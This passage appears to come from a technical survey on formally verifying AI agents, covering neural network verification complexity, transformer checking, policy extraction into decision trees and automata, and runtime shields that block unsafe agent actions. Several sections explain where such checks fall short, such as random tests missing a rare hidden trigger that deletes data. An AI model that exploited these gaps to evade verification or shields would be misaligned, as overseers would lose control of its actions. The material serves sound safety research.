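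The comparison suggests that a language model can find a winning list within minutes in games with 50 states. The model is unreliable, but the checker rejects any wrong list it proposes. The system can't replace exhaustive search for showing that an agent cannot win, because it stops after two failed proposals. Unless the ATL check has ruled out every strategy, a winning list might still exist.

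## Checking a trained network directly

A checker can read the conditions of a rule list one by one. Many AI agents instead run a trained network, which computes each action through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Verifying the network is still a checking problem because the strategy is given, and a computer can quickly find the network's action for any single input. But there are too many inputs to try them all. A network that reads ten 32-bit measurements has 2^320 possible inputs, or about 2 × 10^96, and its weights don't include a list of the states that matter.

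### From a network to linear constraints

A common nonlinear function in such networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron applies it to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a migration agent measures its copying speed x, between 0 and 2 times the target speed, and a network with two neurons computes the size of the correction:

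y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x).

The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, which shows only that y is at most 2. This bound is too weak because the two neurons can't both output 1 for the same x. A checker can tighten it by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is active (its weighted sum is at least 0) or inactive (at most 0).

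| ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(1 − x) | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | y = x − 1 |
| inactive | active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = 1 − x |
| active | active | x = 1 | y = 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 1 | y = 0 |

In each case, the output is a linear function and the inputs satisfy linear inequalities, so a standard linear programming algorithm can find the largest y. The largest y is 1, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would give a counterexample, such as x = 1.95.

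Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use a standard encoding that packs both cases of a neuron into one set of constraints. For a weighted sum z between −1 and 1 and an output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ δ, h ≤ z + 1 − δ,

where δ is either 0 or 1. Setting δ = 1 forces h = z and z ≥ 0, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its size grows only in proportion to the network, but n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of cases.

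Practical tools avoid most of these combinations. A neuron needs a case split only if its weighted sum can be both positive and negative within the region of interest. Branch-and-bound verifiers first compute bounds that are quick to compute, such as "y is at most 2", and split a neuron into its two cases only when those bounds don't answer the question.

### Why a single step is already NP-complete

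Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a region makes a ReLU network violate a linear requirement. A violating input is a certificate, because a checker can run the network on it. If a violating input exists, there is one with a polynomial number of digits, because fixing each ReLU as active or inactive turns the search into a linear program.

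A translation from SAT shows why the problem is hard. The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each variable of a formula. Two neurons compute |x − 1/2|, as in the speed example, and this equals 1/2 only if x is 0 or 1. For a clause such as x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, another neuron computes

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

When the variables are 0 or 1, each clause neuron outputs 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's two outputs are the sum of |x − 1/2| over all n variables and the sum of the clause neurons. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input makes these outputs n/2 and 0.

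This network gets wider as the formula grows, but narrow networks are hard to check too. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete with at most four neurons per layer, and that proving a property for *every* input is coNP-complete. With six neurons per layer, the problem is also NP-complete for all the common smooth activation functions, such as tanh, even if the checker may give either answer in borderline cases.

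A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail to hold for the network as it runs. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a proof about the running system must specify that order or allow for the rounding.

### Unrolling the network and its environment

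An agent's action affects what it observes next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, writes this closed loop as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)),

where π is the network and f is a model of the environment. To check T steps, a verifier can make T copies of the network and the model and connect each copy's output to the next copy's input. If 1,000 neurons need a case split at each step, 20 steps produce 20,000 variables that must be 0 or 1.

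The verifier can instead enclose all the states reachable after one step in a simple shape, such as an interval, and start the next step from that shape. The shape may also contain states that aren't reachable, and this excess can grow from step to step.

Suppose the state x is now the deviation from the target speed, between −1 and 1. The network outputs a correction u = −x/2, and the next deviation is x + u, so the deviation halves at each step. After ten steps it is within about 0.001 of zero. A checker that bounds x and u separately finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and that the next deviation lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bounds are about −57.7 and 57.7. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because bounding x and u separately discards the fact that u always has the opposite sign to x.

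*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes both difficulties in existing tools. Tools that pass enclosures from step to step lose too much precision, and MILP encodings don't scale to large networks. The paper's algorithm, CLIPPER, represents all T steps as one graph and passes linear bounds through it, so a bound on a later state can remain a formula in the initial state. This preserves connections such as the one between x and u. If the bounds are inconclusive, CLIPPER splits either a neuron's cases or the range of a state variable, and processes the subproblems in parallel on graphics processors.

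Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they still call scalability the central obstacle because solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous systems. Verifiers that check only the network, not the loop it runs in, scale to much larger networks.

### How the horizon changes the complexity

Bournez and colleagues also studied whether a network with four neurons per layer can get from one given region to another when it repeatedly receives its own output as input.

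| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| one step | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written as T symbols | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

The proof stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of numbers. In base 4, the digit 1 represents the tape symbol 0 and the digit 3 represents the tape symbol 1, so the tape 101 becomes 0.313, which is about 0.86 in decimal. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. A ReLU network's output can't jump, but it can change gradually across the gap between these ranges, which lets the network distinguish the two digits. Multiplying by 4 brings the next digit to the front. A separate number records whether the network has read an invalid digit, so that starting points that don't represent a tape can't produce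 a false "yes".

Each multiplication by 4 also multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one millionth exceeds 1 after ten steps. The construction therefore needs exact numbers with unlimited digits. A 64-bit number has room for only 32 base-4 digits, so the problem is decidable on a real computer, though the number of possible states is still enormous. The speed controller, by contrast, halves every deviation. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that networks that never enlarge differences are easier to check over long horizons. A contracting loop may still be hard to recognise. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable, meaning that it settles back to its resting state after small disturbances, is NP-hard even when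 the network has a single neuron.

In a deployment game, the environment may also respond in several ways. Akintunde and colleagues studied this case for feed-forward ReLU agents, which have no memory. They write requirements in a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas express that a condition holds after k steps on every branch of possible events or on at least one branch. Checking such formulas is PSPACE-hard and belongs to coNEXPTIME, which leaves the exact complexity open. The class coNEXPTIME contains the problems whose "no" instances have certificates of at most exponential length.

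With two possible responses per step, 20 steps produce 2^20 branches, more than a million. A counterexample to a requirement with nested "every" and "at least one" conditions may involve many of these branches, but a single bad branch violates a safety requirement. Akintunde and colleagues therefore check safety requirements by searching the branches in parallel and stopping at the first violation. They tested this method on a variant of VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

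Without a limit on the number of steps, checking whether the agent eventually reaches its goal has been proved undecidable, even when the environment is deterministic. Either the network or the environment can carry out the undecidable computation, so no general method can check every such system, even if the agent is very simple.

### Agents with recurrent memory

A recurrent network keeps some numbers from one step to the next. Its output at time t depends on the current observation xₜ and its own previous output yₜ₋₁:

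yₜ = ReLU(Wₓxₜ + Wₕyₜ₋₁ + b),

where Wₓ and Wₕ contain the weights and b contains constants. One way to check such an agent is to replace it with a feed-forward network that recomputes everything from the start. If the action at step t needs t copies of the network, 100 steps need 5,050 copies in total. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid this growth by carrying forward a description of the possible memory contents after each step. Their MILP encoding needs fewer variables and, for a fixed number of steps, still gives an exact answer.

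They can also prove some safety properties for an unlimited number of steps. Their method takes a set C of safe states and computes every action the agent could take after any history within C. If every combination of a state in C and one of these actions leads back into C, the agent can never leave C. The method is sound but incomplete. For the speed controller, with C as the interval from −1 to 1, it would combine a deviation of 1 with a correction of 0.5 and fail to find a proof, although the network never makes that correction at that deviation. A check that pairs each state only with the action the network takes there succeeds at once, because x/2 is between −1 and 1 whenever x is. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, extends this work to several agents and to full LTL, again with and without a limit on the number of steps.

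On real hardware, a recurrent network is a finite-state controller. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a network storing D numbers of k bits each corresponds to an automaton with 2^(kD) states. With 256 numbers of 16 bits, that is 2^4096 states. Searching through pairs of memory state and game state therefore works in principle, but it is practical only if the agent reaches very few of them.

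### Transformers with limited and unlimited inputs

Language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. To prove that a model never issues a certain command, a checker has to show that no input makes the model issue it.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether such an input exists for encoders, which read a whole text and give a single verdict.

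| Restriction on the transformer or its input | Does some input lead to the given output? |
|---|---|
| no restriction | undecidable |
| precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable |
| at most n tokens, with n written as n symbols | NP-complete |
| at most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| fixed precision, position codes that repeat regularly | in NEXP |
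| fixed precision, arbitrary position codes | decidable and NEXP-hard |

A limit on the input length makes the problem decidable because a checker can try every text up to that length. This is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Fixed precision has a similar effect to a length limit because it restricts how much the transformer can distinguish in a long text.

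Verifying even very simple transformers is undecidable if their numbers can have unlimited precision. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves this for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens.

Fixed precision doesn't always bring the complexity down to NEXP. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each position copies information from exactly one other position, and proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete even at fixed precision. A small transformer of this type can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows in step with its size, so the shortest input it accepts may be doubly exponentially long. This result probably differs from Sälzer and colleagues' because of the type of attention. Averaging over a long text at fixed precision blurs individual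 tokens, but unique-hard attention can still pick out a single token, such as the nearest earlier marker, at any distance.

Verification can be hard even for a single fixed model, because varying its prompt produces a family of problems to which complexity classes apply. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, construct one fixed decoder, the type of transformer that generates text token by token, and vary only the beginning of its prompt. Proving that no continuation of the prompt, up to a given length, makes the model output a forbidden token is coNP-complete. For an agent, the beginning of the prompt could be the developer's instructions and the continuation could be text from a web page.

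Random sampling can make the problem harder. Suppose the developer wants to prove that a forbidden output has probability at most 1/2 for every prompt. If the only random choice is a final draw from a table of probabilities that the model computes explicitly, the problem is in coNP. If the model samples tokens and then reads them back in, as language models do when they write out their reasoning, the checker has to add up the probabilities of many possible texts, and the problem becomes complete for coNP^PP. This class extends coNP with a subroutine that determines whether more than half of all random choices lead to a given result.

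Feng and Stiller also found a type of transformer that can be checked in polynomial time. Its early layers process only short windows of neighbouring tokens, and a single attention head then combines the results from the whole text. (A head is a unit that carries out attention, and large models have many.) The checker can read the text from left to right, storing only the last few tokens and the best total so far. With two layers that each process the whole text, the problem is coNP-complete again, even with one head per layer.

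### Undecidability and deployed language models

A transformer that writes intermediate steps and reads them back can carry out any computation if the number of steps is unlimited. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) gives the first proof of this for softmax attention, the type that language models normally use, by showing that these transformers can simulate counter machines.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies results of this kind to AI alignment. Deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, and by Rice's theorem it is undecidable for architectures that can simulate every Turing machine. Agarwal adds that deployed language models have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can read at once) and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

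That is correct for the model alone, but an agent can also write files and read them later. If the deployment is modeled with unlimited storage, the whole system can simulate a Turing machine even though the context window is fixed. Akintunde and colleagues' proof, in which the environment does the computing, is an example. The developer can restore decidability by limiting storage or the number of steps.

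Agarwal's second argument is that a verifier running in polynomial time can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 if x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answer for every x outside the range between them, so tests that miss this range can't distinguish the two classifiers.

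Agarwal uses the two arguments to derive the same trilemma as Gumbau Mezquita: no verifier can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time. But the second argument applies only to verifiers that treat the system as a black box. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Similarly, the four cases in the two-neuron example cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. For a verifier with access to the weights, the obstacle is the number of cases, so the question is again one of NP-hardness.

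### Building only the states that the policy reaches

If the game has few enough states, a checker does not have to analyse the network's weights. It builds only the reachable states, as for any other strategy, and runs the network whenever it needs the agent's next action. In the server game with at most one fault, an agent that backs up first has to act in only five states, so five runs of the network are enough to check it, even if the network has billions of weights. This assumes that the network's input is just the state and that it always gives the same action for the same state.

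*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this method to games between trained networks. Some of the games' moves are random, so the method builds a graph of states with probabilities, and a model checker called Storm uses the graph to compute how likely an event is. The largest example is a battle based on the Pokémon video games, in which each player's network has four layers of 256 neurons.

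| Game | Result of building only the reachable states |
|---|---|
| battle with 20 health points and one healing item | 6,720 states and 40,315 transitions in 401 seconds |
| full battle with 100 health points | no result after 24 hours |
| simple betting game with 25 players | 50 states in 5 seconds |
| simple betting game with 100 players | 100 states in 296 seconds |

For the shorter battle, a checker that considers every possible action ran out of memory with a model of 31,502,736 states. The trained players reach only about one in 4,700 of these. In the betting game, the full model became too large at 24 players. The method succeeded with 100 players, but they reach only 100 states, so this is weak evidence that it would work for complicated games. Most of the difficulty in that game came from the time it takes to run the networks.

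Gross also fixes the networks of all players, so the results don't establish whether a player has a winning strategy. A winning probability of 0.34 describes one player against one particular trained opponent. Checking a player against every opponent would mean including every move the opponent could make, which would usually add many states to the construction.

The method also needs a complete model of the environment, written in the language of the PRISM model checker, and it works only on networks that take the whole current state as input and have no memory. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the method replaces it with one that always takes the most likely action. A policy that deletes the data with probability 0.01 in some state and waits otherwise would therefore appear never to delete anything there.

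### How far this is from a language-model agent

The networks in the Pokémon battle have roughly 200,000 weights each. Qwen3-32B, the language model that proposed rule lists for VITAMIN, has about 32 billion, or 160,000 times as many. The methods described here are far from able to analyse the weights of such a model for every input. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works address the verification of transformers, and those it names study robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can change the output.

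Running the model in every reachable state avoids this analysis, but a language model's action usually depends on the history, not just the current state. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and each can return one of ten responses, there are 10^20 possible histories. At one run of the model per second, checking them all would take about three trillion years, even if the model always chose the same action for the same text.

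The checker can merge histories that lead to the same state only if it has proved that the model will act the same way after all of them. A small change in a log file, such as a different time stamp, shouldn't affect whether the agent backs up the data, but the checker has to prove that it doesn't.

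## Can a finite encoding stand in for a learned policy?

A developer who cannot analyse a network for every input could instead check something simpler that behaves like it. The idea is to extract a finite encoding from the trained policy, such as a decision tree or a small controller, and to check that encoding. A proof about the encoding is a proof about the network only if four premises hold:

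1. The policy's relevant behaviour depends on finitely many distinctions, such as whether a backup exists.
2. The extraction method finds these distinctions.
3. The resulting encoding is small enough to check.
4. The verdict on the encoding also holds for the network.

Experiments support the first three premises for many small tasks, though extraction tends to miss rare situations. A verdict about the finite encoding doesn't carry over to the network without further work.

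### How many distinctions a policy makes

Every network on a real computer has finitely many memory states, but a checker cannot handle 2^4096 of them. A finite encoding helps only if a few distinctions between states account for all of the policy's relevant behavior.

Whether a finite encoding can stand in for a learned policy depends partly on the task. An agent that has to repeat an n-bit code needs 2^n memory states, so no small controller can replace it. It also depends on which tests the encoding may use. Suppose a network starts copying exactly when the free disk space is at least the size of the data. A decision tree that compares one measurement at a time with a constant can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. Adding branches makes the steps smaller but never removes them. A rule list that can test the proposition "enough space" needs only one condition to match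 the network exactly.

According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a tree extracted from a policy performs badly if it approximates that policy badly.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", in which every path ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, obtained such trees by imitation, with an algorithm called VIPER. To copy a network that plays the video game Pong, VIPER works as follows:

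1. It runs the network ten times and records every state together with the network's action.
2. It weights each recorded state by how much reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action there, and draws a sample in which states with large weights appear more often.
3. It trains a decision tree on this sample.
4. It runs the new tree ten times and adds the states that come up to the data, each with the action that the *network* would take there.
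5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has trained 80 trees, and keeps the one that does best in tests.

Running the tree is important because its mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from them.

The weights are needed because some decisions matter much more than others. One of the paper's examples amounts to a long corridor with a door near the left end. The network walks left and goes through the door, which earns the full reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, whereas a copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another goal worth nearly as much. An unweighted count of disagreements would therefore favour the copy that always walks left.

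With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes achieved a perfect score in Pong, while an older method without them needed 7,967 nodes. Harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

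The small trees were quick to check. In a simplified version of Pong, where the opponent is a wall, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

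A program can turn any such tree into a rule list, with one rule per path. The 31-node tree has 16 paths and the 769-node tree has 385. Researchers have also extracted short programs by imitation, but Bastani and colleagues report that these did worse than networks even at balancing a pole on a cart.

### Sorting continuous memory into a few nodes

A recurrent network stores its memory as a vector of numbers, so an extraction method has to sort these vectors into a small number of groups. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do this with a quantized bottleneck, a small network that compresses the memory vector into a short code, rounds each entry of the code to −1, 0 or 1, and then approximately reconstructs the vector. They insert the bottleneck into the trained policy, run the policy, and list the codes that occur. Each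 code becomes a state of a finite machine, and a standard algorithm merges the states that behave alike.

A code with 64 entries has 3^64 possible values, but a Pong policy used only about 380. Merging reduced these to three or four states without lowering the score. In Breakout, the extracted machines scored between 377 and 423 points, while the network scored 773. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the extracted machine doesn't. The bottleneck had reproduced this rare situation badly, although it reproduced common ones well.

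The three-state version of the Pong machine also relies on neural components that a proof about the machine doesn't cover. Each state stands for one action, and the next state depends only on the current observation, which is one of ten symbols. A second bottleneck and the network's image-processing layers assign these symbols to the pictures on the screen, so these components determine every action.

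*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) describes a loop that combines extraction with a model checker. If the extracted controller falls short of the required probability of success, the method examines the states that matter most for the failure. The network gets more training if the controller's choices there are nearly random, and the controller gets more memory if they are definite but wrong. In one example, an agent has to reach a goal with probability 0.9 but can't tell three states apart. A controller with one memory node that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3, while one with two nodes that alternates between up and down meets the requirement. For a navigation task with 160,000 states, the loop found a controller with nine nodes and a success probability of 0.98 in a little over two hours.

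### A larger experiment from 2026

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network by trial and error and then train a second network to imitate it. The second network's memory passes through a layer that selects one of a fixed number of nodes. A program then runs this network on every combination of node and observation and records the probability of each action and each next node. These probabilities define a controller, and the model checker Storm computes its exact value in the environment model.

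| Task | States in the model | Earlier solver | Network (estimated) | Extracted controller (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Higher values are better, and those in the last three rows are probabilities of reaching the goal. Every controller in the table has three memory nodes. Training took about 23 minutes, and extraction took two to eight minutes. The loss from extraction was small. On the larger models, the extracted controllers did much better than those of the earlier solver, which searches for a controller without training a network.

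These controllers are larger than their node counts suggest. The evade task has about 158,000 observations, so a three-node controller can have up to about 474,000 table entries. A model checker can process a table of that size, but nobody could review it by hand.

Hudák and colleagues also tested harder problems, in which one controller has to work in many different environments. In one problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When they removed the layer that restricts the memory to a few nodes from the second network, it performed as well as the original. The memory limit had therefore caused the gap, and this policy relied on more distinctions than the controller could store.

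### Learning an automaton by asking questions

These methods learn from recorded runs, whereas Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, chooses its own queries. In a version for policies, a membership query returns the action the policy takes after a given history, which the learner can find by running the policy. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine matches the policy on every history and, if not, returns a history on which they differ.

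Suppose the policy comes from the game with corrupted copies. It inspects the copy, closes the report, and then switches over or repairs according to the latest report. L* fills in a table of the policy's next actions:

| History so far | Next observation "copied" | Next observation "passed" | Next observation "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | inspect | close | close |
| copied | inspect | close | close |
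| passed | switch over | close | close |
| failed | repair | close | close |

The rows for "nothing" and "copied" are identical, so these histories can share a memory state. The other two rows differ from these and from each other, so each needs its own state. L* then extends "passed" and "failed" by one more observation, and every new row matches an existing one. After 30 membership queries, it proposes a machine with three memory states, which is correct.

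If the proposed machine is wrong, a counterexample reveals at least one missing state. The total number of queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. L* is therefore efficient for policies with few memory states, as long as something can answer the equivalence queries.

For a trained network, no method answers them reliably. A common substitute is to compare the machine and the network on random histories, but this can miss a secret sequence like the one in Fortnow and Whang's machine. If the network deletes the data after one particular sequence of 20 observations, each with three possible values, a million random sequences would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of including it.

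M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow showed in the 1970s that a finite set of tests is enough if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states the proposed machine may be missing. Without a known limit, no number of successful tests can prove that the machine and the network are equivalent.

### Machines from the logs of language-model agents

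For language-model agents, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a state or an event. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a state as a combination of the task's status, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls. This definition would produce an enormous number of states, so methods that build state machines from logs discard most of the detail.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each log entry to an activity, usually the name of the tool the agent called. The resulting machine has a starting state and one state per activity. It can move from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in the logs. For twelve public datasets, this produced machines with 7 to 43 states, each in less than a second. The machines can help predict which runs will fail, but they are too coarse for many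 safety checks.

Suppose the logs contain many runs of two types: "back up, read logs, copy" and "read logs, back up, copy". The machine's state records only the latest activity. Since a run can start with "read logs", and "copy" can follow "read logs", the machine also allows "read logs, copy". A checker would report that the agent could copy without a backup, although no recorded run does so.

The machine can also leave out real behaviour. The method drops a transition that occurred only once in the logs, unless the activity had no other continuation. This simplifies the machine, but a single deletion of a database may be what the developer is looking for. The logs may also not contain the deletion. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 runs are enough to observe, with 95 percent confidence, every transition that occurs in at least one percent of a coding agent's runs. For transitions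 that occur in one run in 100,000, the same formula gives about 693,000 runs.

Cho and colleagues found that a single machine perfectly fitted the logs of four language models on a customer-service benchmark. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of activities more than the model does. If so, we can learn little from checking the machine about how the models' decisions differ.

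Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, keep more detail. A language model sorts the agent's actions and observations into categories, and a learning algorithm called Alergia merges histories that are followed by statistically similar recorded behaviour. Two of the resulting models had 41 and 57 states. Each was learned from 20 runs, and a behaviour that occurs in five percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in any of them. The researchers use the models to explain and guide agents, and leave formal verification to future work.

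### An exact table for a language model

A checker can avoid these approximations by running the policy in every reachable state, as in the Pokémon battle. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this method to language models without memory by describing each state in words. The resulting table of actions is a finite encoding that matches the policy exactly, as long as the prompt stays the same and a fixed random seed makes the model repeat its answers.

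The time per state varies a great deal. In a simple stock-trading game, checking the 691 states that one model reached took 678 seconds. Checking another model, which writes out its reasoning, took more than four hours for the 17 states of a game on a frozen lake and exceeded the five-hour limit in the trading game. These were small open models, so their generally poor play is not evidence of how well current models play.

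The objective matters because a model can avoid failure without reaching the goal. On the frozen lake, the agent has to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. One model had probability 0 of falling in, while most of the others had at least 0.96. That model stayed safe because it never got near the goal. It reached only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven.

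### When the encoding and the network disagree

Most encodings are not exact. Suppose an encoding and a network disagree on 0.1 percent of steps, independently at each step. The probability that a 100-step run contains at least one disagreement is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 percent.

Suppose a finite encoding has a 0.1 percent chance of disagreeing with the network at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one disagreement is then about 9.5 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. If the encoding succeeds with probability 0.99 over 100 steps, the check guarantees a success probability of only about 0.895 for the network, because any run with a disagreement might fail. The network's true probability may be much higher, since many disagreements are harmless, but the check doesn't establish that.

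Disagreements between the encoding and the network tend to cluster in unusual situations, so they are rarely independent. Comparing complete runs avoids assuming that they are. If the two agree throughout 300 random runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident that less than one percent of runs contain a disagreement. Lowering that bound to one run in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million runs without a disagreement.

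These averages are almost irrelevant when the environment is adversarial. In the game with corrupted copies, suppose the encoding repairs the copy after a "failed" report but the network switches over anyway. If one copy in a thousand is corrupted, the two behave identically in 99.9 percent of runs. But the environment may corrupt every copy, so the network does not have a winning strategy, although the encoding still does.

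A failed check doesn't carry over to the learned policy either. The counterexample that Z3 found in the Pong tree did not apply to the original network, though Bastani and colleagues note that the network may have others. The later proof that the repaired tree never loses also covers only the tree.

### Proving that the two agree

One way to close the gap is to prove that the network and the encoding always choose the same action. If the network has no memory and the encoding is a decision tree, a checker can do this one path at a time. The inputs that follow each path form a region bounded by linear inequalities, and a network verifier can search that region for an input on which the network's action differs from the tree's. The 769-node Pong tree would require 385 searches, one for each path.

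Each search is NP-complete in the worst case, but it covers only a single decision. The verifier doesn't have to unroll the network over many steps, because it handles the long horizon by checking the tree.

For a recurrent network, the developer must also assign a region of memory vectors to each node of the controller. The verifier then has to show, for every node and observation, that from any vector in the node's region, the network takes the controller's action and updates its memory to a vector in the next node's region. A deterministic controller with three nodes and 889 observations, as in the drone task, would need 2,667 such proofs.

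The encoding often will not match the network exactly, just as the staircase tree does not match the slanted boundary. A safety proof does not need an exact match. The encoding can list several permitted actions for each situation, and the checker can prove that the agent stays safe whichever of them it takes. The verifier then only has to show that the network's action is always on the list. In the server game with unlimited faults, it is enough to prove that the network never chooses "copy" at "start".

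If this succeeds, the developer can keep the original network and has a proof about it. For a large language model, even the single-step proofs are not currently feasible.

### Running the encoding instead

The developer can also discard the network after extraction and run the encoding instead. The verdict then applies directly to the policy in use, however much it differs from the network. Bastani, Carr, Hudák and their colleagues all take this approach. It also makes repairs easier, as with the Pong tree, where one extra test removed the fault.

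Extracting a finite encoding from a learned policy can reduce performance. The loss was zero in Pong, about 4 percent for the running robot and at least 45 percent in Breakout. If the encoding reads symbols that a neural network produces from images, that network remains part of the system and still needs its own check.

This approach suits a controller with a few fixed actions, but not a general language-model agent. A machine with 25 states may record that a coding agent searches, edits and runs tests, but it can't write the edit. The developer could let such a machine choose the type of each step and leave the content to the language model. A proof would then cover the order of the steps but not the code the agent writes.

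### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield is a program that sits between the agent and its environment and blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. To build a shield, one solves the game in advance by backward induction. In the server game with unlimited faults, the shield blocks "copy" at "start" and permits everything else. The guarantee against violations holds for any agent, including a language model that nobody has analysed.

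Like the judge function that Melo and colleagues propose, the shield needs the state as well as the command as input. In the game with corrupted copies, it receives only the observation "copied", as the agent does, so it has to track the belief set and block both switching over and repairing until a report shows which one is safe. Solving the game in advance can take exponential time when the description is compact, but looking up the permitted actions afterwards is usually quick.

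Shields don't normally ensure that the agent finishes its task, but they can if the task has a deadline. Suppose the agent in the server game could also wait, at most one fault could occur, and the migration had to finish within eight moves. The longest run without waiting takes six moves, so the shield could permit two waits at the start and block a third. As the deadline approaches, the shield leaves the agent fewer choices, until the shield in effect determines the agent's actions.

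A verified encoding can also serve as a backup controller. The network chooses each action as long as every possible response to it leads to a state from which the encoding would still win. Otherwise, the encoding takes over. This keeps the network's better performance in ordinary situations, and disagreements between the two no longer threaten safety. The developer has to compute all the states from which the encoding wins, not just check that it wins from the starting state. The arrangement again needs a deadline to guarantee that the task gets done, since the network could otherwise move among winning states forever.

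For language-model agents, Cho and colleagues mention AgentSpec and ShieldAgent, which enforce safety rules written in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a looser approach, ProbGuard, which learns a random process from recorded runs and warns when the agent is likely to reach an unsafe state. Such a warning can be useful, but it is a prediction and does not rule out the violation the way a shield computed from a correct model does.

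### The environment model

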